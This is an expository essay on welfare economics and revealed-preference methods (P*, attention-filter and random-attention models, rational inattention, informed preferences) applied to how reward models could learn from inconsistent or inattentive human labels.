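Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, calculated P* from ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households. The households had not chosen from every possible set of bundles, and P* contained cycles for 19% of them. In a laboratory experiment where people chose from every subset of the options, P* contained no cycles, as the theorem guarantees.

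Collecting choices from every subset quickly becomes impractical. With n options there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 sets of two or more, or 11 sets for four replies and 502 for nine. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine replies at a time, so they picked a favorite from a larger set. But a developer who breaks a ranking of nine into 36 pairs, and treats each pair as a separate choice, no longer has a record that the favorite was picked from all nine.

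*The transitive core* (Nishimura 2018) proposes a criterion for choices from pairs. Leaving ties aside, x ranks above y if x beats y, x beats everything that y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. In the cycle above, a beats b, but b beats c and a loses to c, so a does not rank above b. The other two pairs fail in the same way, so none of the three replies ranks above another. A fourth reply that lost to all three would still rank below them. The criterion never produces a cycle, and it keeps the whole ranking when the pairwise choices are consistent. Like P*, it may leave many pairs unranked.

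### Three replies under time pressure

Suppose one labeler judges three replies to a question about taking two common medicines together. Reply A warns of a dangerous interaction in a plain paragraph. Reply B is polished but leaves out the warning. Reply C leaves it out too and is hard to follow. The developer gives her either ten minutes or thirty seconds, and shows the replies in alphabetical or reverse order. Four option sets under four conditions make sixteen choice situations, and these are her (invented) choices:

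| Replies offered | Ten minutes, alphabetical | Ten minutes, reverse | Thirty seconds, alphabetical | Thirty seconds, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | A | B |
| A, C | A | A | A | A |
| B, C | B | B | B | B |
| A, B, C | A | A | A | B |

She never picks C when A or B is available, so A P* C and B P* C. A and B appear together in eight situations. She picks A in six, but in the other two she is rushed, sees B before A, and picks B. P* therefore does not rank A against B, and both are optimal. A developer who relied on P* would learn to avoid the clumsy reply but not learn that the warning matters.

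If the developer had a good reason to exclude the thirty-second choices, P* would rank A above B above C. Excluding choices can never remove a ranking from P*, but it can add a bad one. If the developer had collected only the choices in the last column, P* would rank B above A above C, and no choice in the data would conflict with that ranking. The method can reveal the effect of haste only if someone varies the time limit.

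P* is also fragile. If she had run out of time after glancing at the first reply on the screen, the bottom-right entry might have been C. She would then have chosen C once with both A and B available, and P* would no longer rank any pair, even though the other fifteen choices were the same.

Even when P* ranks pairs, it gives a learner a partial order rather than a score. It ranks A above C but doesn't show by how much, and the odds a trained model gives to each reply depend on the size of that gap. The learner also can't treat A and B as tied. Suppose someone fixes a typo in A, and the labeler always picks the corrected version over the original but still picks B over either when she is rushed and sees B first. If A and B had equal scores, the corrected version would have to score higher than B, but her choices contradict that ranking.

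Sometimes no score can match P*. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, P* ranks a above b and b above c, but it does not rank a against c, because the chooser once picked c over a. Any score that puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. A partial order would have to do the same, so P* is not a partial order in this case.

### Complete rankings from inconsistent choices

Some economists would accept overruling a few choices in return for a complete ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking that comes closest to what the person did. For each choice, they count the available options that a candidate ranking places above the one she picked. These are the options that would have to swap places with her pick to make the choice fit. The cost of a ranking is

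the sum over choices of (how often the choice occurs) × (number of swaps it needs),

and the best ranking is the one with the lowest cost. An older measure, due to Houtman and Maks, counts how many choices one would have to throw out to make the rest consistent. It treats picking the worst of ten replies the same as picking the second best, whereas the swaps measure charges nine swaps for the former and one for the latter. With pairs the two measures agree, because a choice that does not fit always needs exactly one swap.

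For the medicine replies, the ranking A, B, C needs two swaps across the sixteen choices, and B, A, C needs six. The swaps measure therefore puts A, the reply with the warning, first, whereas P* did not determine which reply came first. But the swap counts depend on the conditions under which the developer happened to collect labels. If more than half of the data came from the last column, with the four option sets still equally common, the ranking with the fewest swaps would put B first.

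Bernheim and Rangel had already objected to following whichever choice is more common. An analyst can create any number of slightly different ancillary conditions, so there is no natural way to count them. People may also choose best in a rare condition. This second objection is serious for labeling, because careful reading costs developers more than quick reading and they will usually have less of it.

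The swaps measure can even rank two options in the opposite order from P*. In an example of Apesteguia and Ballester's, with numbers filled in, 45% of the observations are choices of x from {x, y}, 45% are choices of y from {y, z}, 5% are choices of z from {x, z}, and 5% are choices of y from {x, y, z}. The ranking x, y, z has a swaps value of only 0.10, and every other ranking has a value of at least 0.45. But the person never picked x when z was available, so z P* x. The swaps measure ranks x above z, despite her choice of z from {x, z}, because there are many more observations of the other pairs, and they favor x over y and y over z.

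Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers a person's true preference if, for every pair of options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the sets that contain both. Several standard models of error satisfy this condition, including those that add random noise to the value of each option and those in which the chooser occasionally picks an option by mistake. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumer choice with infinitely many possible bundles, under a suitable version of the condition.

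The result also improves on Bradley–Terry fitting in Xing's three-reply example. There, 60% of labelers chose A over B, 60% chose A over C, and 88% chose B over C, and the fitted rewards put B first. If the three pairs are equally common, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 31% of the votes and B, A, C contradicts 37%, so the swaps measure puts A first. B's large win over C cannot lift B above A, because swapping A and B in the ranking changes only how many of the votes between those two it contradicts.

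Limited attention can break the condition, though. The swaps measure tolerates limited attention as long as majorities still choose the better option. But Apesteguia and Ballester say that their measure may fail when people choose the best of the options they happen to consider, because people will seldom choose a good option they seldom notice. They suggest a generalized version for such cases. A default can cause the same failure in pairs. If only 43% of labelers choose the accurate answer because the wrong one sounds confident, the swaps measure ranks the wrong answer first.

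### How much does P* rank?

The most common complaint about P* is that it may rank very few options. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) compare it with approaches that start from a model of how people choose, and favor the model-based approaches. Bernheim and Rangel themselves concede that P* may be extremely coarse when choices conflict badly.

One of their applications shows how coarse the resulting ranking is. Suppose someone discounts everything after today by an extra 5%, and the domain includes every way of staging her decisions day by day. Under some stagings, she is tempted each day to settle for a little less, and the discount applies again each time. By their formula, a plan that pays off in thirty days ranks above another that pays off on the same day only if its payoff, measured in utility, is more than four times as large. In almost any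 reasonable comparison of savings plans, the payoffs would fall short of that ratio.

They reply with convergence theorems. As a person's choices approach those that would maximize a single utility function, P* approaches the standard ranking by that function. They illustrate this with a shopper who divides her budget between two goods after seeing an arbitrary number that affects how much she wants one of them. Every bundle between her choice at the lowest number and her choice at the highest is an optimum. This range shrinks to a single bundle as the number's influence disappears. An analyst can therefore adopt P* before knowing how inconsistent people are, and will lose little if the inconsistencies turn out to be small.

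The theorems apply only when errors are small, meaning that every choice, in every situation in the domain, comes close to the best available. They do not cover someone who makes rare but very bad choices. If a labeler picks the safe backup script 999 times and the destructive one once, that one error is not small, and it leaves the two scripts unranked. The theorems are reassuring about slight differences in wording, but a wrong ranking there would do little harm anyway.

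Bouacida and Martin's data are more encouraging. In the laboratory, 102 students chose among plans for paying out €48 in installments. There were two groups of four plans, and each student chose from every subset of each group. About half of the students chose inconsistently, but for them P* still ranked 80% of the pairs on average and left about 1.3 optimal plans per choice. In the grocery data, every household was inconsistent at some point, yet P* ranked 99% of the pairs of bundles that a household had bought.

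So the fear that P* would rank almost nothing seems exaggerated for one person choosing for herself. But neither dataset was designed to vary conditions such as time limits or display order, and adding conditions can create conflicts but not remove them. Preference data for reward models also pool many people, most of whom see a given pair at most once. For groups, Bernheim and Rangel again require unanimity, so one outcome counts as an improvement on another only if it ranks higher by each person's P*.

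Unanimity is hard to get from noisy labelers. Suppose a reply is better by 2 and labelers attend to it fully, so that each picks it with probability 88%. If they choose independently, all of them pick it about 28% of the time with ten labelers and 8% of the time with twenty. More labels would therefore make a Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap more precise but make P* less likely to rank the pair. A developer could discard stray votes as mistakes, but would need a way to tell a mistake from the vote of a labeler who noticed a flaw the others missed.

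Limited attention causes a worse problem when the choices do agree. Suppose nobody spots the flaw in the faulty backup script under any time limit or display order that the developer tries, and everyone chooses it because they like its layout. Then P* ranks the faulty script above the safe one. P* can't correct this, because it never overrules a choice that people made in even one situation, and they made this choice in all of them. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay gave a supermarket example in which P* goes wrong in a similar way, and they concluded that one has to model what the shopper noticed.

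## The view that inattention should be modelled and the preference behind it recovered

Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who has a stable ranking of the products, notices only some of them, and picks the best of those she notices. An observer must infer both her ranking and what she noticed from what was available and what she bought. A reward model built on this view would target the ranking, even where her choices go against it.

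Without some assumption about attention, the outsider can't get anywhere. It is always possible that she noticed nothing except the product she bought, in which case her purchases fit every ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore impose a single condition. Write Γ(S) for her consideration set when the options in S are available. Then Γ is an attention filter if

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

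The condition is that removing an option she had not noticed does not change what she notices. Someone who reads only the first page of search results meets it, because deleting a link on page two leaves page one unchanged. So does a car buyer who considers only the cheapest, the safest and the most fuel-efficient car. The condition also holds for someone who weighs what is worth inspecting. If she considers a and b but not c or d, and d sells out, she has no new reason to look at c.

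The condition can fail if the number of options affects how people read. A labeler who skims because there are nine replies on the screen might read more closely if there were eight, even if the missing reply is one she would have skipped.

### What a changed choice reveals

Suppose a person picks x from a set that includes y, but picks something other than x when y is removed. If she had overlooked y, removing it would have left her consideration set unchanged, and she would have picked x again. She must therefore have noticed y, and since she still picked x, she prefers x to y.

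These rankings can be chained, so if x ranks above y and y above z, x ranks above z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their condition, one can learn nothing more about her preferences from her choices. If the chains leave two options unranked, either could rank higher and still fit all her choices, given different assumptions about what she noticed. The rankings also reveal inattention, because if she prefers x to y but takes y when x is available, she did not notice x.

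Choices can show that the model is wrong. The classical test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires every set S to have a best option, which the chooser picks whenever it is available and her pick comes from S. Masatlioglu and colleagues weaken this requirement so that it applies only when removing the best option would change her choice, since that is the evidence that she noticed it. Choices pass the weakened test exactly when the revealed rankings never form a cycle. For example, they fail if she picks x from {x, y, z} but not after y is removed, and picks y from {x, y, w} but not after x is removed. The first switch reveals that she ranks x above y, and the second reveals the opposite.

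The test is not demanding. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, note that the model can explain any pattern of choices among three options. With four options, it can explain 324 of the 864 possible patterns, where patterns that differ only in the options' names count as one.

The cycle discussed under P* shows how the inference works. A person chose a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, b, c}. Two quite different people could have made these choices.

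| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| True ranking, best first | c, a, b | a, b, c |
| Notices in {a, b, c} | a, b | a, b, c |
| Notices in {a, b} | a, b | a, b |
| Notices in {b, c} | b | b, c |
| Notices in {a, c} | a, c | c |

The first person likes c best but overlooks it whenever b is available. The second likes c least and takes it from {a, c} only because she misses a. Both prefer a to b, and the rule gives the same result, because removing b from the full set changes the choice from a to c. The choices do not determine where c ranks. P* also ranked b above c, which would be wrong for the first person.

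A stronger assumption about attention would settle it. Carpentiere and Petralia study a chooser who finds some options easier to consider than others and ignores an option when an easier one is available. When her choice changes, the option she switches to must be better than the one she gave up. She therefore prefers c to a and a to b, as in the first column. The assumption rules out the second column, where the person notices a among three options but misses it when only c is beside it.

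Masatlioglu and colleagues also prove that this model fits exactly the same choices as one in which the person sees everything, discards some options by one rule and picks from the rest by another. This makes it hard to correct for inattention, because a diner who ignores the veal whenever there is a vegetarian dish may have overlooked it or ruled it out on principle. They accept that inattention can partly reflect what a person wants, but think that anyone who argues this needs a more specific account of how the person forms her consideration sets.

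### The supermarket

In Masatlioglu and colleagues' supermarket example, a shopper ranks four products, from best to worst, as t, x, z, y. The shopper visits only the first of two aisles, each of which holds two products. The boxes of x and y are too big to share an aisle. The store fills the first aisle first, always puts y and z there if it has them, and adds t only if there is room after placing everything else.

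| In stock | First aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | y | y |
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

Whenever the store stocks y, it puts x in the second aisle, where she never goes. She never buys x when y is in stock, so P* ranks y above x even though she prefers x.

The attention-filter model correctly recovers a shopper's preference for x over y, even though she never chooses x when y is available. The model assumes that removing a product she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. When x, y, z and t are all in stock, she buys z, and when y sells out, she switches to x. She must therefore have noticed y and still chosen z, so she prefers z to y. When z sells out too, she switches from x to t, so by the same reasoning she prefers x to z, and therefore x to y.

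However, the choices leave t, her favorite, unranked. Whenever she buys t, removing another product doesn't change her choice, so she might have bought it because she noticed nothing else. Bernheim and Rangel can also reply to the example that an analyst should leave out choices in which the shopper misperceived what was on offer. That requires evidence of what she perceived, whereas the attention-filter model requires only an assumption about how what she notices changes with the stock.

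### Why pairs reveal nothing

Suppose a labeler compares two replies, as in most preference data, and picks x from {x, y}. To learn that she prefers x to y, we would have to remove y and see her choice change. But removing y leaves only x, so her choice can't change. Pairs alone therefore reveal no preference under this model, however many a developer collects. Any ranking of the replies fits the data, because she may have noticed only the reply she picked each time.

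A larger menu can help recover the labeler's preference. Suppose X and Y are polished replies and Z is a plain one with an important warning. A labeler picks X over Y, X over Z, and Y over Z, but picks Z when she sees all three. A reward model fitted to the pairs would rank Z last. Yet removing either X or Y from the menu of three changes her choice, so the attention-filter model ranks Z first. Masatlioglu and colleagues explain such choices by supposing that a person searches harder when the decision is difficult. The labeler simply takes the polished reply when there is only one on the screen, but when there are two she has to read closely to decide between them, and then she finds the warning.

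To get such evidence, a developer would have to show the same labeler a menu of three or more replies and then the same menu with one reply removed. A ranking of nine replies is not enough. The choices it implies are perfectly consistent, since removing a lower reply never changes which one is on top, and perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing under this model. That includes the choices of the labeler with ten minutes in the medicine example, who always picked the reply with the warning when she could.

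Inconsistent choices may not reveal the comparison that matters either. Marketing researchers have found that adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than y but not clearly worse than x, can move people from x to y, and removing it moves them back. These switches show only that people prefer y to the decoy, which was already clear, and not whether they prefer x or y.

### Assuming at least one comparison

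Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, measured how much this matters in practice. They used an experiment in which 113 students at Waseda University in Japan chose among ten plans for receiving 2,400 yen in installments. Each student chose from 20 menus of two to eight plans. Under the original attention-filter model, the choices of 63% of the students revealed no preference. About half of these students chose fully consistently, and the others were inconsistent in ways that the model can't use. On average, the model recovered about 1% of the 45 possible comparisons between plans.

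Freer and Nosratabadi then assumed that people notice at least two options before they choose. They call this an attention floor. If someone picks x from {x, y, w}, a floor of two implies that x beats y or x beats w, without showing which. If they also pick y from {y, w}, then y beats w, so x must beat w either way. Combining such inferences recovered 20% of the comparisons on average, compared with 63% under full attention.

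| Options noticed, at least | Students whose choices fit | Comparisons recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 35% |
| 4 | 69% | 44% |
| 8 (full attention) | 34% | 63% |

The last column averages over the students whose choices fit each assumption, so the full-attention figure covers only the most consistent third. Adding the floor of two worsens the fit only slightly and makes the model easier to refute. Simulated random choices fit the original model 96% of the time, but fit the model with the floor only 46% of the time. Freer and Nosratabadi report that their results hold even when they drop the menus of two.

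When there are only two options, a floor of two means full attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues had pointed out that choices from every pair would then reveal the whole ranking. The assumption is reasonable for a labeler with two replies in front of her, but it means taking her choices at face value again. If she glances at both backup scripts and picks the faulty one, a model with a floor of two implies that she prefers it.

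### Attention that varies by chance

The same person can notice different things on different days, and labelers differ from one another. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) treat the set of options a person considers as random. They assume that removing an option never makes the person less likely to consider a particular set that did not include it. It follows that if removing b makes the person less likely to choose a, the person prefers a to b. The model can also describe a group, provided that its members have the same preferences and differ only in what they notice.

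Cattaneo and colleagues' example of an online shopper shows the danger of making stronger assumptions about attention. She likes c best, then a, then b. She does half her searches on a tablet, where the search engine shows only the first two available products from the list b, a, c. She picks a on the tablet when all three are for sale, but if b is unavailable, c moves up and she takes it. Across all her devices, removing b cuts her choices of a from 50% to 15%. Their rule correctly infers that she prefers a to b and leaves c unranked. An earlier model, which gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight, fits the same percentages perfectly but wrongly ranks c last.

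Choices from pairs are again uninformative without a further assumption, since removing b from {a, b} raises the share choosing a to 100%. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest assuming that people notice both options at least as often as they notice only a, and at least as often as only b. A majority for a then reveals a preference for a. If people preferred b, they would choose a only when they noticed it alone, which the assumption limits to at most half the time.

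But in our earlier example, 57% of labelers chose the confident wrong answer over the accurate one. Under this assumption, we would conclude that they prefer wrong answers. They may have read both answers and missed the error, in which case they overlooked a fact about an option rather than the option itself.

### Deriving a formula for overlooked facts

Xing motivates his formula for this second kind of inattention, log-odds = η + βΔ, with the economic theory of rational inattention. In this theory, people decide how much to find out before choosing, and finding out takes effort.

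Suppose a labeler compares replies A and B. Let ω (omega) stand for the relevant evidence, such as which of two scripts has a flaw. She doesn't know ω at the start, but she has a prior μ(ω), the probability she gives to each possibility. Choosing A when the evidence is ω gives her a payoff u(A, ω). Her strategy is a set of probabilities P(A | ω) and P(B | ω) of choosing each reply, given the evidence. P(A) and P(B) are the averages of these over her prior. She picks the strategy that maximizes

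expected payoff − κ × I,

where κ (kappa) is the cost of a unit of information and I is the information that her choice carries about the evidence:

I = sum over ω and over both replies a of μ(ω) × P(a | ω) × log[P(a | ω) / P(a)].

If she chooses without looking, P(a | ω) equals P(a) for all ω, so I is zero. The more closely her choice follows the evidence, the larger I becomes.

To find the best strategy, take one possible ω and shift a little probability from B to A. Per unit of probability, her expected payoff rises by

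μ(ω) × [u(A, ω) − u(B, ω)],

and the cost of information rises by

κ × μ(ω) × {log[P(A | ω) / P(A)] − log[P(B | ω) / P(B)]}.

The shift also changes the averages P(A) and P(B), but those effects on I cancel out. If the best strategy gives both replies some chance, the gain and the cost must be equal, since otherwise she could do better by shifting a little more or a little less. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

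log[P(A | ω) / P(B | ω)] = log[P(A) / P(B)] + (1/κ) × [u(A, ω) − u(B, ω)].

This has the same form as Xing's formula. The attention multiplier β is 1/κ, so the difference in payoff has less effect on choices when information is harder to acquire. The default η is the log-odds of choosing A before she looks at any evidence.

Suppose that the two backup scripts are equally likely to have the flaw and that the safe one is worth 2 more. By symmetry, there is no default. If κ is 1, she picks the safe script 88% of the time. If finding the flaw takes so much effort that κ is 10, she picks it only 55% of the time, as in the hidden comparison described earlier.

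Now suppose she has learned that the better-formatted of two replies is better by 2 nine times out of ten, and worse by 2 the tenth time. With κ still at 1, her best strategy is to stop reading and always pick the better-formatted reply. The theory implies this for any κ above about 0.91. This is a sensible use of her time, but she now misses every flaw in the better-formatted reply, whereas she would catch most flaws if the odds were even.

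This last case is one reason Xing describes his formula as motivated by the theory and not derived from it. The derivation works only when the best strategy gives both replies some chance of being chosen. If the labeler knows from the start which reply is worth more, she has nothing to find out and picks it every time. Xing's Δ is a fixed number for each pair, so treating it as a payoff difference the labeler knows would create this situation.

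Another reason is that the derived formula gives the probability of a choice for a particular ω, rather than the probability averaged over all possible values of ω. In the example with even odds, the average chance of picking the left-hand script is 50% whatever κ is, because that script is the safe one half the time.

Xing also wants η to cover effects of order and format that are unrelated to a rational strategy. The formula holds exactly, with β = 1/κ, if the evidence is settled but unknown to the labeler, her best strategy gives each reply some chance of being chosen, and her payoff matches the developer's criterion. The last condition is a strong assumption for a labeler who is paid by the task.

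A developer who knew β and η could recover Δ by subtracting η from the log-odds and dividing by β. For the scripts with β = 0.1, a log-odds of 0.2 becomes a gap of 2, which is correct. But dividing by a small number magnifies errors. With 100 votes, a share of 55% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the shares one standard error away, 50% and 60%, would give gaps of 0 and 4. The developer would also need to estimate β, which generally can't be done from pairwise labels alone.

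### Inferring beliefs and biases along with preferences

AI researchers had already tried to recover preferences from flawed choices. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from her behavior, usually by assuming that she pursues them well, apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman argued in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that real mistakes are more systematic. For example, someone might smoke every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

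Evans and colleagues simulate people who walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. These people can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open, and can give too much weight to immediate rewards. A reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where a larger k means more impatience. Only some of the simulated people foresee their own impatience. Evans and colleagues start with a prior over preferences, beliefs, degrees of impatience and amounts of random error, then use Bayes' rule to update all of these together after watching someone's route.

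In one example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. The program infers either that she acts very randomly or that she prefers the cafe and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store. She may be avoiding temptation, but if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. This last explanation is closest to the case of a labeler who overlooks a fact, because Beth's choice reflects what she believed as well as what she wanted.

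One test used three trips by the same person, who went to the donut store twice and the cafe once. A model that does not allow for impatience infers that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, because her detour on the cafe trip looks like an effort to avoid temptation. They showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% also thought she preferred the cafe.

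This is weak support. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Even clear agreement would show only that the program's inferences match people's, not that either are right, and Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority for later work. The method also assumes a view of welfare in which the value of a meal before discounting for delay is the person's real preference and the pull of the donut is a bias. Many people would agree with that view, but the trips can't establish it.

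The same reasoning can be applied to the backup scripts, with invented numbers. Suppose a developer believes that 95% of labelers care about keeping their backups. A labeler who cares misses the flaw 80% of the time, and then picks either script with equal probability. If she sees the flaw, she picks the safe script. A labeler who doesn't care picks either with equal probability. Someone now picks the faulty script. The probability that she cares is

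(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 94%.

The developer's opinion has barely changed. This is a sensible response to an inattentive choice, and much better than concluding that the person who made it likes losing backups. But the conclusion rests almost entirely on what the developer already believed. When people really disagree, such as about how blunt medical advice should be, a developer with a confident prior could explain away almost any choice as a mistake.

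Later researchers have extended the approach to other kinds of imperfect chooser. Horter and colleagues apply a similar idea to chatbot labels by giving each comparison its own rationality parameter. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning how to achieve them. They prove that some methods work if her performance improves in certain ways, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

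Much of the field still assumes that people choose well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work alongside a parallel literature in economics and find that both assume people maximize expected reward. Both also face the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behavior. Methods that rely on this assumption have still been useful. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes people prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But drivers repeat many of their trips and experience the delays themselves, whereas a labeler who picks a faulty script may never learn that it was faulty.

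## The view that the target is what people would choose if fully informed

If a labeler later learned that the script she had picked deleted somebody's backup, she would probably wish she had picked the other one. On the fourth view, a reward model should target the choice she would have made with that knowledge. Her actual choices are evidence about this target, and so is anything else that shows what she would choose under better conditions. A developer can gather such evidence by asking her to reread the scripts slowly, pointing out the line that deletes the backup, or showing her what happened to the files.

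### What "fully informed" could mean

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into opening a café. One reply encourages him. The other works through the rent and the slow winter months and concludes that he would probably run out of money.

The simplest standard is what he would choose, with the wants he has today, if he noticed everything relevant in both replies. Xing's deliberative reward is closest to this, except that a developer may set the criterion. A more demanding standard is the judgement he would endorse on reflection. Even if he still preferred the encouraging reply after a close reading, he might decide that he does not want an adviser who flatters him. A developer could also ask for his verdict after he has lived with the outcome.

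That last standard is sensitive to luck. Say the café has a 30% chance of succeeding, and that success is worth 1 to him and failure −1. Opening it is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, compared with 0 for keeping his savings. Yet of every ten people who followed the encouraging reply, about three would look back and praise it. A hindsight standard therefore has to average over the possible outcomes rather than rely on the one that occurred.

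### Between what people pick and what is good for them

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several goals that an AI system could align with. A user might ask for a script that copies a folder and deletes the old backup to save space.

| Goal | What the system would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Copy the folder and delete the old backup, whatever happens to the copy |
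| Expressed intentions | Make sure that a usable backup remains, since that is the point of the request |
| Revealed preferences | Skip the check on the new copy, because he has always skipped such checks |
| Informed preferences | Include the check, because he would want it if he knew how often copies fail |
| Interests | Recommend a further copy elsewhere, even if he would not bother with one when fully informed |

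Gabriel's last goal, values, is to do what is morally right, as the individual or society defines it.

He objects to revealed preferences for several reasons. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. Some of their preferences concern how other people should live, and some are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. And ordinary behavior provides little evidence about what people prefer in emergencies, where getting the answer right may matter most.

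Informed preferences avoid mistakes caused by missing facts and poor reasoning, but many other problems remain. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can have full information, reason soundly about means, and still pursue any end. A fraudster who reads two drafts of a scam email with perfect attention will prefer the one that fools more people. Someone who has adapted to deprivation may know all the facts and still ask for too little. A developer who adopts this target therefore still needs limits from another source.

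Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, reply that a person's ends can also be irrational. On their view, a person who devotes his life to counting blades of grass is making a mistake, however much he knows. Gabriel considers this idea too contested to build on. He finds more agreement about interests, because most people accept that health, security and relationships are part of a good life. But knowing people's interests is not enough to decide how to weigh one person against another, and he ends up favoring principles that combine several of the goals.

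*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Better information clearly helps with misinformed preferences, but it is much less clear that it helps with underspecified, harmful or adaptive ones.

### Why not measure well-being directly?

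A developer who wants people's lives to go well could ignore their choices and ask them how satisfied they are. The informed-choice standard still relies on choices, but uses the ones people would make if fully informed. Several economists and psychologists have argued for measuring well-being directly, and Bernheim has argued at length against using such measures as the foundation for welfare.

His basic objection is that a report of happiness is not the same as happiness. If a gunman threatens to shoot a woman unless she says she is extremely happy, she will say so. An economist could exclude reports made under threat because they misstate how people feel, but then the report is not the standard. Milder pressures raise the same difficulty. If a policy makes people poorer and also encourages a norm against complaining, their reports may improve.

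People also have to invent their own scale. Bernheim considers someone who uses the midpoint for whatever she has come to expect:

report = midpoint + (well-being now − expected well-being).

Suppose chatbot users rate replies this way from 1 to 5, and over two years the average reply becomes twice as useful to them. Once their expectations catch up, the average rating is 3 again. Bernheim uses the same argument to show that flat reported happiness does not imply that economic growth fails to make people better off. Side-by-side comparisons are less exposed to this problem. If a user judges two replies at the same moment with the same expectations, the effect of those expectations cancels out in the difference between the ratings.

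Bernheim also doubts that any single number can measure how well a person's life is going. Someone asked about her happiness may leave out the satisfaction of having behaved honorably. She may also judge her life as a whole differently at 25 than at 50, and neither judgment is obviously the right one. Brain scans would not solve the problem, because researchers can tell which activity goes with pleasure only by comparing it with what people report or choose. Bernheim also suspects that many people would choose a real two-week vacation over a pill that gave them all the same sensations and the belief that the trip had really happened, and sees no good reason to overrule them.

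These objections are reasons not to treat a satisfaction score as welfare itself, but they do not rule out using such scores as evidence of welfare. The hindsight experiment described below uses satisfaction scores alongside other measures.

### Whose informed judgement?

A paid labeler who understood everything about two replies might prefer the shorter one because she could finish sooner. Xing defines deliberative reward by the developer's criterion, so it excludes her welfare.

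But that criterion may not match the user's informed preference. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine he can safely take. After reading two replies carefully, he might prefer the one that gives a dose and explains the risks. The developer, worried about lawsuits, might prefer the one that sends him to a doctor. The labeler might personally agree with the user but follow the developer's guidelines. All three could have read both replies in full, so paying more attention would not resolve the disagreement.

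Deliberative reward comes closer to what an informed user would choose if the guidelines tell labelers to judge from the user's position, but not if they tell labelers to protect the company. Even when labelers judge from the user's position, they are strangers who can only imagine what the user would choose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also asks whether developers should consider only the user or also other people whom a reply affects. "What people would choose if fully informed" is therefore an incomplete target until someone specifies which people count.

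### Showing shoppers a hidden cost

Economists have tested what happens when people notice something they normally overlook. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2007), in *Salience and Taxation*, worked with a grocery store whose shelf prices left out sales tax. For three weeks they posted tax-inclusive prices for 750 products. Demand for those products fell by roughly 8% relative to other products and to nearby stores. The tax had not changed, so many shoppers had apparently not been taking it fully into account.

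A new price tag might also discourage people from buying by making the tax seem more important than it is. But the researchers found a similar pattern without posting any tags. Increases in state excise taxes, which are part of the posted price of alcohol, reduced drinking significantly more than increases in sales taxes, which the store adds at the register.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, replicated the underreaction with 2,998 online shoppers. They also showed that the welfare loss from such mistakes depends on both the average level of attention and how much attention varies between people and between tax rates. This variation would also matter for a developer who corrected every label by the average amount of inattention, because she would correct careful labelers too much and careless ones too little.

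The lightbulb experiments in Allcott and Taubinsky's *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015) come closer to measuring an informed choice. Compact fluorescent bulbs cost more than incandescent ones but use about a quarter of the electricity. People who bought incandescents may have preferred them, or may have overlooked the electricity bill.

*The Lightbulb Paradox* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes the online experiment. The researchers gave each of 1,533 people in a nationwide US sample $10 to shop with. Most made fifteen choices between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents, at different prices. Some then read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, counting both bulbs and electricity. Others read facts about lightbulb sales that favored neither kind. Everyone then made fifteen more choices,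 and the researchers carried out one of each person's choices, picked at random, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

The cost information raised the fluorescent bulb's share at equal prices by about 12 percentage points, to 77%. On average, people became willing to pay $2.30 more for it, on top of the $2.90 premium they would already have paid. About 23% of the informed group still chose incandescents. Some of them may have disliked the fluorescent light or its slow warm-up, and on the informed-choice view those dislikes count.

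The same researchers then surveyed 1,087 shoppers in four large home improvement stores and showed a random half the energy costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. Among those who went on to buy suitable bulbs, the information raised the share choosing fluorescents by only 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −5.0 to 5.8. An extra 20% discount raised it by about 10 points, so shoppers' choices could still change in the store. Allcott and Taubinsky suggest that displays in the aisle may already have informed the comparison group, or that the busy store made the new information harder to remember and use.

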